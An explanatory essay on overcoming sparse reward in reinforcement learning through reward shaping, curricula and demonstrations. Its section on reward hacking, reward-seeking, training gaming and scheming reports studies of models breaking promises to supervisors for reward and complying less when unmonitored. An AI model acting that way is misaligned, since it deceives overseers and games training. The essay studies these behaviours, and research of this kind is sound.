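# Curricula, reward shaping and demonstrations as ways past sparse reward, and whether varied training could lead to training gaming

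## Why sparse reward stops learning, and what a bridge changes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment (a video game, a simulated robot arm, a set of math problems) and receives reward, a numerical score for what it did. A training algorithm then changes the agent so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Reinforcement learning has produced strong Go and Dota players and is now a central stage in training large language models.

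Reinforcement learning works badly when reward is sparse, meaning that the agent is rewarded only for completing a task and not for partial progress. An agent that never succeeds by chance gets no information about how to succeed. To get around this, engineers order tasks from easy to hard, reward intermediate progress, start the agent close to the goal, or train it on recordings of success. Each method breaks a task that the agent cannot learn all at once into steps that it can learn. Such steps might also arise unplanned. Developers train frontier language models on large and varied collections of tasks, and some of those tasks may happen to reward the early stages of a behavior that nobody set out to teach.

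### Policies, episodes and the policy gradient

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. Most policies are partly random. They assign a probability to each possible action in a given situation, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, and its return is the total reward over that attempt. In the standard formulation, given in *Part 1* of OpenAI's Spinning Up course, the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many episodes.

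The same terms apply to language models. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, treat the model as the policy, each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, and a whole response as an episode. Reward is typically zero until a grader scores the finished response, so these models usually learn from sparse reward.

A neural network's policy depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. The policy gradient is the list of slopes that gives the change in expected return for a small change in each parameter, and training moves the parameters uphill along it. The simplest algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE, estimates the gradient from played episodes:

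∇J(θ) = E[ R · ∇ log π(actions) ]

J is expected return, R is the return of one episode, and ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that makes the actions just taken more probable. After each episode, the algorithm moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to R, so they do not change when R is zero.

The smallest example has one parameter. Suppose the agent either succeeds, for reward 1, or fails, for reward 0, and suppose its success probability is p = σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Expected reward is then p itself, and its slope is

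dJ/dθ = p(1 − p).

A success raises θ by 1 − p, a failure leaves it unchanged, and a share p of all episodes succeed, so the average update, which is the slope, is p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the slope is 0.25. At p = 0.01 it is about 0.01, and at one in a million it is about a millionth. The slope also approaches zero as p approaches 1, but by then little remains to learn. When p starts out small, the number of updates needed before success becomes common grows roughly as 1/p, even if the algorithm uses the exact slope.

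Training therefore strengthens a rewarded behavior only in proportion to how often the agent already produces it. This does not depend on the S-curve. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) writes the gradient for any policy as the probability of success times the average push among successes, plus a similar term for a partly rewarded fallback answer. It proves that this gradient shrinks to zero as nearly all answers become errors. For pass/fail rewards in general, *VICO* (2026) derives the same p(1 − p), up to a bounded factor, when the algorithm subtracts the average reward from each score as a baseline.

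With that baseline, a failure scores below average and so carries some information about what to avoid, but only after the first success. Until then the average is zero too, and every episode scores exactly average. Group-relative training of language models has the same problem, because it scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. By the formula in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), a group of N attempts carries a signal with probability 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N, which is close to zero when the success rate p is.

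### A lock with ten choices

A combination lock shows how quickly p can fall. Suppose a lock opens only after ten correct left-or-right choices in a row, and a wrong combination gives no hint about where the mistake was. Random play opens it with probability (1/2)^10, or once in 1,024 episodes. With twenty choices, that drops to once in 1,048,576. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) cites Koenig and Simmons (1993) for this problem.

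With ten choices, sparse reward is a minor obstacle. About 38% of runs of 1,000 random episodes contain no success, but a longer run will contain one, and each success then makes later ones more likely. If training lifts each choice from 50% to 60% correct, the lock opens about once in 165 episodes. With twenty choices, a run of 1,000 random episodes has a 99.9% chance of containing no success, and even at 60% per choice the lock would open only once in 27,000 episodes. Real tasks can be this hard. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) studies a closely related problem, a chain in which one wrong step ends the episode, and finds early returns similar to those in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is notoriously hard for learning agents.

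*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) describes a chain of H + 2 states, with four actions in each, where a more precise estimate of the gradient would not help because the gradient itself is tiny. If the policy picks the right action less than a quarter of the time in every state, the exact gradient is no larger than (1/3)^(H/4), and so are many of the higher derivatives. Estimates from random play will usually be zero. The chain is not hard for every method. According to the same paper, other exploration algorithms, designed for environments whose states fit in a table, solve it in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with its length. But a language model mostly can't use these algorithms, because the texts it might write do not fit in a table.

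### Flat regions, local optima and valleys

The lock is an example of a flat region, where nearby policies all earn about the same reward and the gradient is close to zero. Exploration can also fail because of a local optimum or a valley, though people often describe these as flat regions too. At a local optimum, the agent already earns some reward, and small changes to its policy earn no more. In a valley, the intermediate policies earn less than the current one. Any of the three can put a low-reward region, a set of policies that earn almost no reward, between the current policy and a better one.

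The gradient can be close to zero even when the model sometimes earns reward. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that must apply L operations in sequence to reach the right one of d possible end states. When L exceeds a critical length, the untrained model still gets the right answer about one time in d, but the gradient is exponentially small in L. A lucky guess earns reward for whatever wrong steps preceded it, so these successes don't push the model in a useful direction. The success rate sets an upper limit on the learning signal, but the actual signal can be far smaller.

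A local optimum looks different because the agent receives reward and training appears to work. *Exploration by Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a chain in which the agent starts one step away from a reward of 1/1000, with a reward of 1 at the far end. Each time the agent collects the small reward, training makes the step toward it more likely and the already rare walk to the far end even rarer.

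Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, separate the two effects in a model simple enough to solve on paper. An agent chooses a number and earns reward for landing near a target. When distant misses still earn graded feedback, learning time grows only with the logarithm of the starting distance. When only near hits earn reward, and the agent has only that one number to learn, the time grows exponentially with the square of that distance, measured in units of the target's width. They then add a penalty for effort, which is larger for large numbers. A second optimum can then appear near zero, and agents that start close to it stay there permanently, which Vastola and colleagues call quitting. The second optimum disappears if exploration is wide enough or the target broad enough. A useful schedule therefore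 starts with wide exploration or a broad target, and narrows it only once the agent is close enough to the target that it won't drift back toward zero. The model has one action per episode and no learned estimate of future reward, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in practice.

The "diabolical" lock in *PC-PG* (2020) is an example of a valley. Each correct step along a lock of length H carries a penalty of 1/H, a wrong step leads to a dead end with no penalty, and the best reward at the end is 5. In a simplified version with ten steps and two choices per step, opening the lock every time earns 5 − 1 = 4, and giving up at once earns 0. A policy that gets each step right with probability q has a negative average return until q reaches about 0.75. The gradient points toward giving up until q passes roughly 0.62, so an agent that starts by choosing at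 random (q = 0.5) will learn to give up.

The near edge of a valley is a local optimum, so the categories overlap, but the distinction affects which remedy works. More episodes help on flat ground, at least in principle, because one will eventually succeed, but in a valley they mostly give a more accurate estimate of a gradient that points the wrong way.

### What a bridge changes

A bridge is any change to rewards, tasks, starting points or data that lets a learner cross a low-reward region in steps that are each rewarded. The ten-choice lock can illustrate all four kinds of change.

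Changing the rewards could mean giving a reward of 1 for each correct choice, which raises the slope for each choice from 1/2,048 to 1/4. Changing the tasks could mean practicing first on a three-choice lock, which random play opens once in eight tries. An agent that starts with nine choices already set correctly has to guess only the last one, so it succeeds half the time. A recording of someone opening the lock supplies the right answer for every choice, so the agent doesn't have to find the combination by chance.

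Some of these methods have theoretical support. In Huang and colleagues' model, outcome rewards alone leave the gradient flat in one region, and training can escape it through either supervised training on worked steps or a mixture of problem lengths that rises gradually enough. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that, for policies stored as a table of probabilities, a small gradient implies a nearly optimal policy if training starts often enough in the states that a good policy visits. That condition fails if training always starts at the end of a chain farthest from the reward.

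A bridge works if the learner gets reward as it takes each step, and if the behavior continues after the bridge is removed.

A proposed bridge can reward every step yet teach behavior that doesn't last once the bridge is removed. An agent rewarded for turning the dial in either direction will learn to turn it, but nothing maintains the habit after that reward stops. In the lock that penalizes correct steps, an aid can be removed safely once it has brought the agent to q = 0.9, because the original rewards then favor continuing to q = 1. If the aid is removed at q = 0.55, the penalties drive the agent back to quitting. Whether the behavior survives therefore depends on where the learner is when the aid ends, as well as on how the original reward treats the behavior the bridge leads to.

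### Reward hacking, reward-seeking, training gaming and scheming

Neither test requires the behavior to be good. Four terms describe the bad behaviors that matter most here, and they are easy to confuse.

Reward hacking is earning reward through a flaw in the grader or environment without doing the intended task. In a well-known example, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners kept circling and crashing into targets for points, and never finished the race. The agent did this without any concept of a grader or of reward.

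Reward-seeking does involve such a concept, because the model chooses its behavior according to what it believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented articles so that it comes to treat a chosen claim as true. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke an explicit promise to a supervisor 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty.

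Training gaming is narrower, because the model must understand that it is being trained and aim at reward for that training, either as its final goal or as a means to something else. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, compares it to an engineer who works to get good performance reviews rather than to make good widgets. The engineer might like good reviews for their own sake, or want them because they lead to a raise and a nicer house.

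Scheming is training gaming done to gain power, for goals that extend beyond the training episode. In a toy case that Carlsmith takes from earlier work, a robot wants to go to place B but goes to A throughout training, so that training doesn't change its goal and it can go to B afterwards. Carlsmith knew of no natural example in 2023. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) deliberately gave a model traits that made it comply less when it believed nobody was monitoring it. Reinforcement learning then widened this difference in compliance, although the reward did not favor scheming.

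In that experiment, the researchers supplied the starting traits. It is less clear whether ordinary training could produce them, and Carlsmith notes doubt about whether training could turn a non-schemer into a schemer through small changes that each improve reward. Half-formed thinking about graders takes effort and may earn no reward, so a model might have to pass through a low-reward region to become a schemer. It remains an open question whether the many environments used to train frontier models unintentionally provide a bridge across that region, and whether training gaming would persist after the environments that first rewarded it were gone.

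## Adding rewards for partial progress

The most direct way to get past sparse reward is to change the reward. Reward shaping adds reward for intermediate progress to the reward for finishing the task. The agent trains on the sum, but its designers still judge it by the task reward alone. An agent that has never finished the task can then still learn which of its attempts came closer, but it can also learn to collect the extra reward and ignore the task.

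### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal 1,000 meters away. They added a reward for driving toward the goal. In their account of the first experiments, quoted in Klassen's (2016) slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, because they had not punished it for driving away from the goal. The agent received reward for the roughly half of each lap that it headed toward the goal and lost none on the other half, so it could keep accumulating reward by circling until the episode ended.

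The same mistake can occur in a row of four squares, A, B, C and a goal G. The agent starts at A and moves one square left or right at a time, except that moving left from A leaves it at A. Only entering G earns a reward, which is 1, and doing so ends the episode. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ, here 0.9. The direct route reaches G on the third step, after two steps of delay, so it is worth 0.9² = 0.81.

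Now suppose the designer adds a bonus for every step to the right, worth 1.2 from A, 1.1 from B and 1.0 from C. (These unusual values allow a comparison below.) The direct route is now worth 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × (1.0 + 1) = 3.81. An agent that shuttles between A and B forever collects 1.2 on every second step, for a total of 1.2/(1 − 0.81), or about 6.32, so the best policy under the new reward never reaches the goal.

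### Rewarding changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that does not have this problem. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), which is higher for states that look more promising. This is the potential function. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives, in addition to the task reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

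Roughly speaking, the agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses that reward when it moves back. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this shaping reward does not change which policies are optimal.

The reason becomes visible when one adds up F over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second comes one step later, so it contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the two terms containing Φ(s₁) cancel. The same happens at each later step. After T steps only the two ends remain:

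total shaping reward = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the episode never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero, and so does the first term, provided that the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, which also makes the first term zero. Either way the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to the return of every policy and cannot change how they rank.

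In the row of squares, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so that A, B, C and G have potentials −3, −2, −1 and 0. A step from A to B then earns 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2. The other steps to the right earn 1.1 and 1.0, the same bonuses as before. But steps back now lose reward. Going from B to A earns 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7.

| Behavior from square A | Task reward alone | With bonuses for steps right only | With potential-based shaping |
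|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.81 | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| To B, back to A, then to the goal | 0.66 | 4.29 | 3.66 |
| Between A and B forever | 0 | 6.32 | 3.00 |

With potential-based shaping, every row of the table is exactly 3 higher than the task reward alone, because −Φ(A) = 3. Looping cannot raise the total, since an agent that goes straight to the goal collects the same 3 and gets the task reward sooner. The round trip from A to B and back does earn a shaping reward of 1.2 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.57, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) warns against the common shorthand that a loop earns nothing.

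The theorem also has a version for individual actions. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Under potential-based shaping it becomes

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

The amount subtracted is the same for all actions in a state, so the best action remains the best. Klassen points out that the identity holds for all policies, not just optimal ones. A policy that is slightly worse than optimal in the shaped problem is therefore worse by the same amount in the original one.

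Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, any change outside the potential-based form may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer makes further assumptions about the environment. Each such bonus therefore does damage in some environment, but not necessarily in the one at hand. In the ten-choice lock, an agent that keeps a reward of 1 for each correct choice gets a total that depends on its behavior, so this reward is not strictly potential-based. Yet opening the lock is still the best policy, because the agent cannot go back and make the same correct choice twice. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that harmless rewards outside the potential-based form exist in every nontrivial environment. The advantage of potentials is that a designer can use them without knowing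 much about the environment.

### The boat had no finish to preserve

People often tell the story of the boat-racing agent alongside that of the bicycle, but the mistake was different. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), CoastRunners players score points by hitting targets along the route and get no direct reward for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a while, and circled there, hitting each one just as it came back. It scored on average 20% more than human players.

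DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. This is a fair diagnosis if finishing the race is the task. A boat that circles can earn more points than one that finishes, whereas potential-based shaping rewards would add up to the same total for both. A potential that measured distance along the course would have subtracted reward when the boat turned back.

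But the points were the agent's whole reward, with no separate reward for finishing. If OpenAI had added a good potential function, the theorem guarantees that the best policy for collecting points would have stayed the same, including the circling. Potentials fix faulty hints about how to reach the goal, like the one the bicycle's designers gave, but they don't help when the task reward itself is wrong.

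### Conditions that break the guarantee

The cancellation leaves a term for the last state of the episode, and implementations most easily go wrong in handling it. For example, in the row of squares without discounting, square C could have a potential of 3 and every other square a potential of 0, with a time limit that ends the episode. If the designer forgets to reset the potential at the end, an agent that waits at C until time runs out keeps a shaping reward of 3. An agent that enters the goal loses that 3 and receives 1, so waiting next to the goal gives a higher total. If the potential is set to zero at the end of every episode, the agent gets a total of 0 for waiting and 1 for entering, as in the original task. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this rule also covers episodes cut short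 by a time limit. Strictly, the final potential can be nonzero as long as it doesn't depend on what the agent did.

To give advice about actions, such as "turn right here", a designer may want a potential Φ(s,a) that depends on both the state and the action. The identity then becomes Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a), so the amount subtracted differs between actions. Suppose going right is truly worth 0.8 and going left 0.7, and the designer recommends going right by giving it a potential of 0.3 and left a potential of 0. After learning, the shaped values are 0.5 for right and 0.7 for left, so an agent that picks the higher value goes left, against the designer's advice. To act optimally, it has to add Φ(s,a) back before comparing actions.

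Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found this error in a published method called dynamic potential-based advice, which learns an action-dependent potential from any advice a person gives. Its inventors had argued that the agent could skip the correction as long as the potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this isn't sufficient and that bad advice can make the agent settle on a suboptimal policy. The proper correction, which they then derived, restored the guarantee, but in their tests good advice no longer made the agent learn faster.

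A potential may also change during training, for example when the designer's estimates improve. The terms still cancel if each step uses the old state's potential from when the agent left it and the new state's potential from when the agent arrived, a result Bahrpeyma credits to Devlin and Kudenko (2012). However, many algorithms store past steps and train on them again later. If the program keeps the stored potential for the old state but looks up the current one for the new state, the terms no longer cancel and the proof no longer applies.

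### A potential is a starting guess

Potential-based shaping does not alter the goal, so its benefit must come from changing how the agent learns to reach it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows exactly how this works for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values, one for each pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the entry for the action just taken toward the reward received plus γ times the highest entry for the next state.

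Wiewiora compares two such learners, one that receives shaping rewards and one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to each of its table entries for state s. When they go through the same experiences, both tables change by the same amounts, because the unshaped learner's higher entries for the next state add γΦ(s′) to its update and its higher entry for the current state subtracts Φ(s), which together equal the shaping reward. The tables continue to differ by Φ(s), but that difference is the same for every action in a state, and almost all the usual rules for choosing actions depend only on differences between actions. The two learners therefore behave identically under those rules. Wiewiora advises adding Φ(s) to the initial table entries instead of using shaping rewards.

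The equivalence is exact when values are stored in a table and the potential is fixed. Bahrpeyma cautions against extending it to neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others, and it fails for potentials that change over time. It is still the best way to understand a potential, as a first guess at how good each state is, which experience later overwrites. A poor guess can be worse than none. Wiewiora notes that in tasks with a single goal, an agent whose estimates start too low may take time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal even once. In deterministic environments, estimates that start too high reduce this to polynomial time.

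For an algorithm that follows the policy gradient there is a more awkward consequence. Shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the average potential of the starting states:

J′(θ) = J(θ) − E[Φ(s₀)].

The last term does not depend on θ, so J′ and J have the same gradient everywhere. On the twenty-choice lock, the exact gradient is as small with potential-based shaping as without it, and on the lock that penalizes correct steps, the valley is just as deep. Shaping of this kind also has no effect in group-relative training of language models. All attempts at a problem start from the same prompt, so shaping adds the same constant to each attempt's total score, and comparing attempts within the group removes it.

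Potential-based shaping can speed up the learning of value estimates, because the agent gets informative reward long before its estimates are accurate. Q-learning consists mostly of learning such estimates, and many policy-gradient programs learn them too. But potential-based shaping can't create a slope where policies all earn the same return, because that requires raising the return of some policies relative to others. The reward of 1 per correct choice did raise the slope on the ten-choice lock, but only because the agent keeps that reward. Getting nine choices right and one wrong now earns more than getting them all wrong, whereas the task reward ranks the two equally. A designer who needs a slope therefore has to give up the general guarantee of potential-based shaping and rely on knowledge of the particular task.

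### The guarantee is about optimal policies, not about a training run

The invariance theorem does not determine how much an agent will have learned by the end of a limited training run. Müller and Kudenko show this in a grid of 25 by 25 squares, where the agent has to cross from one corner to the other. As the potential they used the true optimal value of each square, which is the best state-by-state guidance possible. The result depended almost entirely on the agent's initial Q-values, although the theorem applied equally to all the values they tried. With every Q-value starting at −1 or at 1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 steps. Starting from 0, it found a good route quickly but took much longer to settle on it. Starting from 0.01, it found a good route quickly and settled on it without that delay.

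The row of squares shows how such a failure comes about. The potential is again minus the distance to the goal, and the Q-learner's table starts at zero. If the learner's first move is a step left from A, it bumps into the wall, stays at A and receives 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3. "Left" now looks better than the untried "right", so the learner chooses it again, and the estimated value of "left" climbs toward 3. "Right" is the better move, with a true shaped value of 3.81 against 3.73, but the learner discovers this only through many random exploratory moves.

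Giving A, B and C potentials of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, with G still at 0, avoids the trap. The steps to the right then earn 0.27, 0.24 and, with the task reward included, 0.4. Bumping into the wall earns nothing and steps back earn about −0.3, so a learner that starts from zero prefers each correct step as soon as it has tried it. But the potentials must not be too large. If they were 0, 1 and 2, entering the goal would earn 1 − 2 = −1, and the learner would at first avoid it.

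Müller and Kudenko turn this into a rule. In the early updates, a step becomes more attractive if its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the initial Q-value, so a designer can add a constant to all nonterminal potentials until only steps that make progress exceed that threshold. In their grid with a single reward at the goal, only agents with the matching constant reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. When they instead gave the agent a reward of −1 for every step, the recommended constant made the potentials strongly negative. Ending an episode anywhere then gave a large positive shaping reward, because the potential jumped to zero. In some runs the agent learned quickly, but in others it got stuck returning to a square where the time limit had once ended an episode.

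The recipe also worked with a neural network in Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The potential was the car's speed. The task gives a penalty of 1 per step, and a shift of 1, which cancels that penalty, produced the best policies of the values tried. The only other setting that solved the task reliably was no shift.

Even a well-chosen potential can produce a negative shaping reward for a step in the right direction. If γ is 0.99 and the current state has a potential of 0.5, the next state's potential must be more than about 0.005 higher for the shaping reward to be positive. Small steps are common in robotics, where the state changes little from one moment to the next.

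### When a good guess saves experience

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how much exploration prior knowledge about states can save a learner that explores systematically. The standard version of its algorithm, UCBVI, gives every action a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the action more often, so in the worst case the agent has to explore the whole environment. The paper's version also receives a rough estimate Ṽ(s) of each state's value and a factor β such that the true optimal value is never more than β times the estimate.

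The algorithm caps the value the agent can assign to a state at βṼ(s), and it scales the exploration bonus by the estimate Ṽ instead of by the length of the episode. Because of the cap, the agent soon stops taking an action if even the most optimistic estimate of its value is below what the agent can get elsewhere. It also stops visiting states it can reach only through such actions. The main term in the resulting bound on regret, the total reward lost while learning, grows with the number of remaining states, not the total number of states.

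The saving therefore depends on how much the estimate can rule out. It was large in a maze where the agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at the left end, because the estimate lets the agent ignore the right half. It was much smaller in a single corridor with the goal at the far end, where there is nothing to ignore. Estimates with β of 1.2 or 1.5 worked about equally well, but very large values of β hurt, especially where only a few paths led to the goal.

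These were small mazes with one table entry per state, and Gupta and colleagues made the estimates by distorting the true optimal values, which a designer facing a new task wouldn't know. Their algorithm also doesn't add F to the reward, so the bound explains why knowledge about states helps but doesn't guarantee that every potential function will. They remark that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping. Most applications rely on rewards carefully designed by hand, which may be biased, and large projects such as OpenAI's Dota 2 agents needed a great deal of this manual design.

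### Fading the extra reward out

If a handmade reward helps at first but distorts behavior later, one remedy is to withdraw it in time. Behboudian and colleagues proposed a way to do this called policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES. The agent learns the value of the handmade reward, which they call advice, separately from the value of the task. The advice influences the agent's choice of actions with a weight that starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount each episode until it reaches zero, after which only the task reward counts. In their experiments, agents learned faster with good advice and still reached the optimal policy when the advice was misleading.

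Fading out the shaping reward ensures that a wrong incentive ends, but the agent may not have crossed the low-reward region by then. On the lock that penalizes correct steps, an agent that hasn't crossed it when the weight reaches zero will drift back to quitting, however smooth the schedule was. The guarantee holds for algorithms that would find the optimal policy on their own, given enough remaining time, but many algorithms wouldn't, which is why sparse reward is a problem.

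Forbes and colleagues tested this in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent rarely scores without an extra incentive to explore. The usual incentive is a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which can also lead the agent to take pointless risks. They combined the bonus with PIES and with two methods that convert any bonus into potential-based form, one of which waits until the last step of the episode and then subtracts all the bonus the agent has collected. None of these agents did better than one that received the unmodified bonus, and the changes that made the bonus safe also stopped it from being useful.

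Their own method, ADOPS, interferes less with the bonus. It compares the agent's estimates of future task reward and future bonus, and changes the bonus only where it would otherwise lead the agent to choose an action that the task reward alone would not favor, or to reject one that the task reward would favor. The bonus can therefore continue throughout training, and its total can depend on the agent's actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS outperformed the unmodified bonus. The proof that it preserves the optimal policies assumes exact values, but a real agent has only estimates, which are least reliable in the parts of the game it has not reached yet.

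### Letting a model write the potential

Designing a potential function for a complicated environment takes expertise. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) use a model that can read images and text to help produce one. They show it pairs of pictures of a simulated robot arm with a one-sentence description of the goal, and ask which picture is closer to the goal. A second, smaller network learns a score from the answers, which is scaled to between 0 and 0.9 and used as the potential. The upper limit is below the goal reward of 1 so that reaching the goal is always worthwhile.

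The models making the comparison were small open models with 8 and 16 billion parameters, and they were not very good at it. When the arm had to press a button, 59.4% of the answers were correct, compared with 49.5% for always naming the same picture. For opening a door and opening a drawer, the model did no better than always naming the same picture. The best result was 75.3%, for opening a microwave.

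The potentials still helped. With sparse reward alone, many runs never reached the goal. With the learned potential, all runs on the button task and on a similar task with a window came close to the optimal policy within 200,000 steps. On the button task they were faster than runs with a hand-designed dense reward, though that reward was not potential-based and may have led to suboptimal policies. Performance on three tasks in a cluttered simulated kitchen improved more slowly and less reliably. On the door and drawer tasks, the gain over sparse reward was slight, and the hand-designed reward remained far better.

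An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, adds the learned score directly to the task reward. It did about as well as the potential-based method on the window and microwave tasks, but it interfered with learning on the button task and two of the kitchen tasks, where the model's errors created lasting false incentives. When the score is used as a potential instead, errors slow learning but don't change the goal.

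Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a fixed rate. On the door task, better answers began to bring clear gains at 60% accuracy. Runs with mostly wrong answers did worse than sparse reward at first, as expected, since their potential pointed away from the goal, but they eventually did better, even when every answer was wrong. Müller and Kudenko suspect that any such reward makes the agent move around more. If so, part of the gain with real models may also come from extra movement rather than from the information they provide about doors and buttons.

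The potential in these experiments changes each time new answers come in, and the program recomputes the shaping reward of all stored steps. Bahrpeyma's analysis covers this case. Because both halves of each reward use the same new potential, the terms cancel and the optimal policies are preserved at every moment. But the agent faces a series of different shaped problems, and its value estimates have to catch up after every change. No theorem yet establishes how fast the potential can change before the agent fails to keep up.

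## Ordering tasks from easy to hard

In a curriculum, the trainer changes which task the agent practices, usually moving from easier to harder ones. Each task can keep its sparse reward, whereas reward shaping keeps the task and adds rewards along the way. The agent carries its policy from one task to the next, so it starts each harder task with a better chance of success than an untrained agent would have.

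### The overlap condition

A curriculum works only if the policy learned on each task already succeeds occasionally on the next one. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) informally states that an agent that has mastered the simpler task must be able to discover a policy for the harder one through random exploration. More precisely, let p be the success rate on task k + 1 of the policy learned on task k, and let N be the number of episodes the trainer can run. The expected number of successes, N × p, must be well above 1, because training can reinforce only successes that occur.

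If the trainer gives up on any task that yields no success in 1,000 episodes, training directly on the twenty-choice lock will almost certainly fail. The agent could instead practice first on a lock with seven choices and then on one with fourteen, before trying the one with twenty. Each combination is the beginning of the next, and the agent practices each lock until it gets every choice right 99.9% of the time.

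| Lock | Success rate of an untrained agent | Success rate after mastering the previous lock |
|---|---|---|
| 7 choices | 1 in 128 | (first task) |
| 14 choices | 1 in 16,384 | 1 in 129 |
| 20 choices | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 65 |

At each stage the agent can expect at least seven successes in its first 1,000 episodes, so the sequence works.

If only the middle lock's tenth choice is changed to left, while the final lock still requires right, the middle lock remains exactly as hard to learn. But an agent that has mastered it goes left at the tenth choice 99.9% of the time, so it opens the final lock only about once in 65,000 episodes. A run of 1,000 episodes then has a 98.5% chance of containing no success. Extra practice on the middle lock makes this worse. An agent that stopped practicing at 99% accuracy per choice would open the final lock about once in 7,300 episodes. A sequence of tasks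 can therefore rise smoothly in difficulty and still fail if the behavior rewarded on one task doesn't earn reward on the next.

Matiisen and colleagues tested a sequence of tasks in Minecraft. The final task was to find a target in a maze of four rooms separated by walls and lava. Agents that trained only on this maze made no progress. Agents that started with a single room and moved through mazes of two and three rooms on a fixed schedule learned the final maze to an acceptable level.

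### Choosing tasks by success rate

A trainer who doesn't know in advance which tasks overlap can measure it during training. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this for agents that must learn to reach many places, such as every point in a maze. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the current goal and nothing otherwise. Each round of training has four steps:

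1. The agent practices on a set of goals, and the program records the fraction of successful attempts at each.
2. The program labels a goal as suitable if this fraction lies between 0.1 and 0.9.
3. A neural network learns to propose new goals that resemble the suitable ones, while a second network learns from the labels to judge the proposals.
4. The program assembles the next set, two thirds from new proposals and one third from goals of earlier rounds, so that the agent doesn't forget them.

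The lower limit enforces the overlap condition, and the upper limit keeps the agent from practicing what it has already mastered. The slope p(1 − p) at either limit is more than a third of its maximum, so the agent practices where it can learn fastest. The exact limits made little difference to the results.

An untrained agent would fail at almost any randomly chosen goal, so Florensa and colleagues let the agent move around and used the places it happened to visit as the first goals. In a maze with several paths, the average success rate over all goals then rose from 1.4% to 98% within 100 rounds of training. A simulated four-legged robot also learned to get around a U-shaped maze, and it learned faster with this method than with the alternatives they tried. Choosing goals evenly from the whole space worked badly because most were out of reach.

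In *Region Growing Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Molchanov, Hausman and colleagues (2018) also adjust the distance between old and new tasks. Their program finds new tasks through short random movements from familiar positions. It makes the movements larger when the agent's success rate is above 70% and smaller when the rate is lower.

Success rates can mislead these methods when the outcome depends on luck. If a coin flip decides whether the agent succeeds, its success rate stays at 50% and the program keeps selecting the task, even though the agent has nothing to learn from it. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, warns that measures of intermediate difficulty are sensitive to such randomness. Florensa and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that some policy reliably reaches every reachable goal.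 Small samples also cause errors. An agent that reaches a goal 10% of the time will fail four attempts in a row about 66% of the time, and the program will label the goal as too hard.

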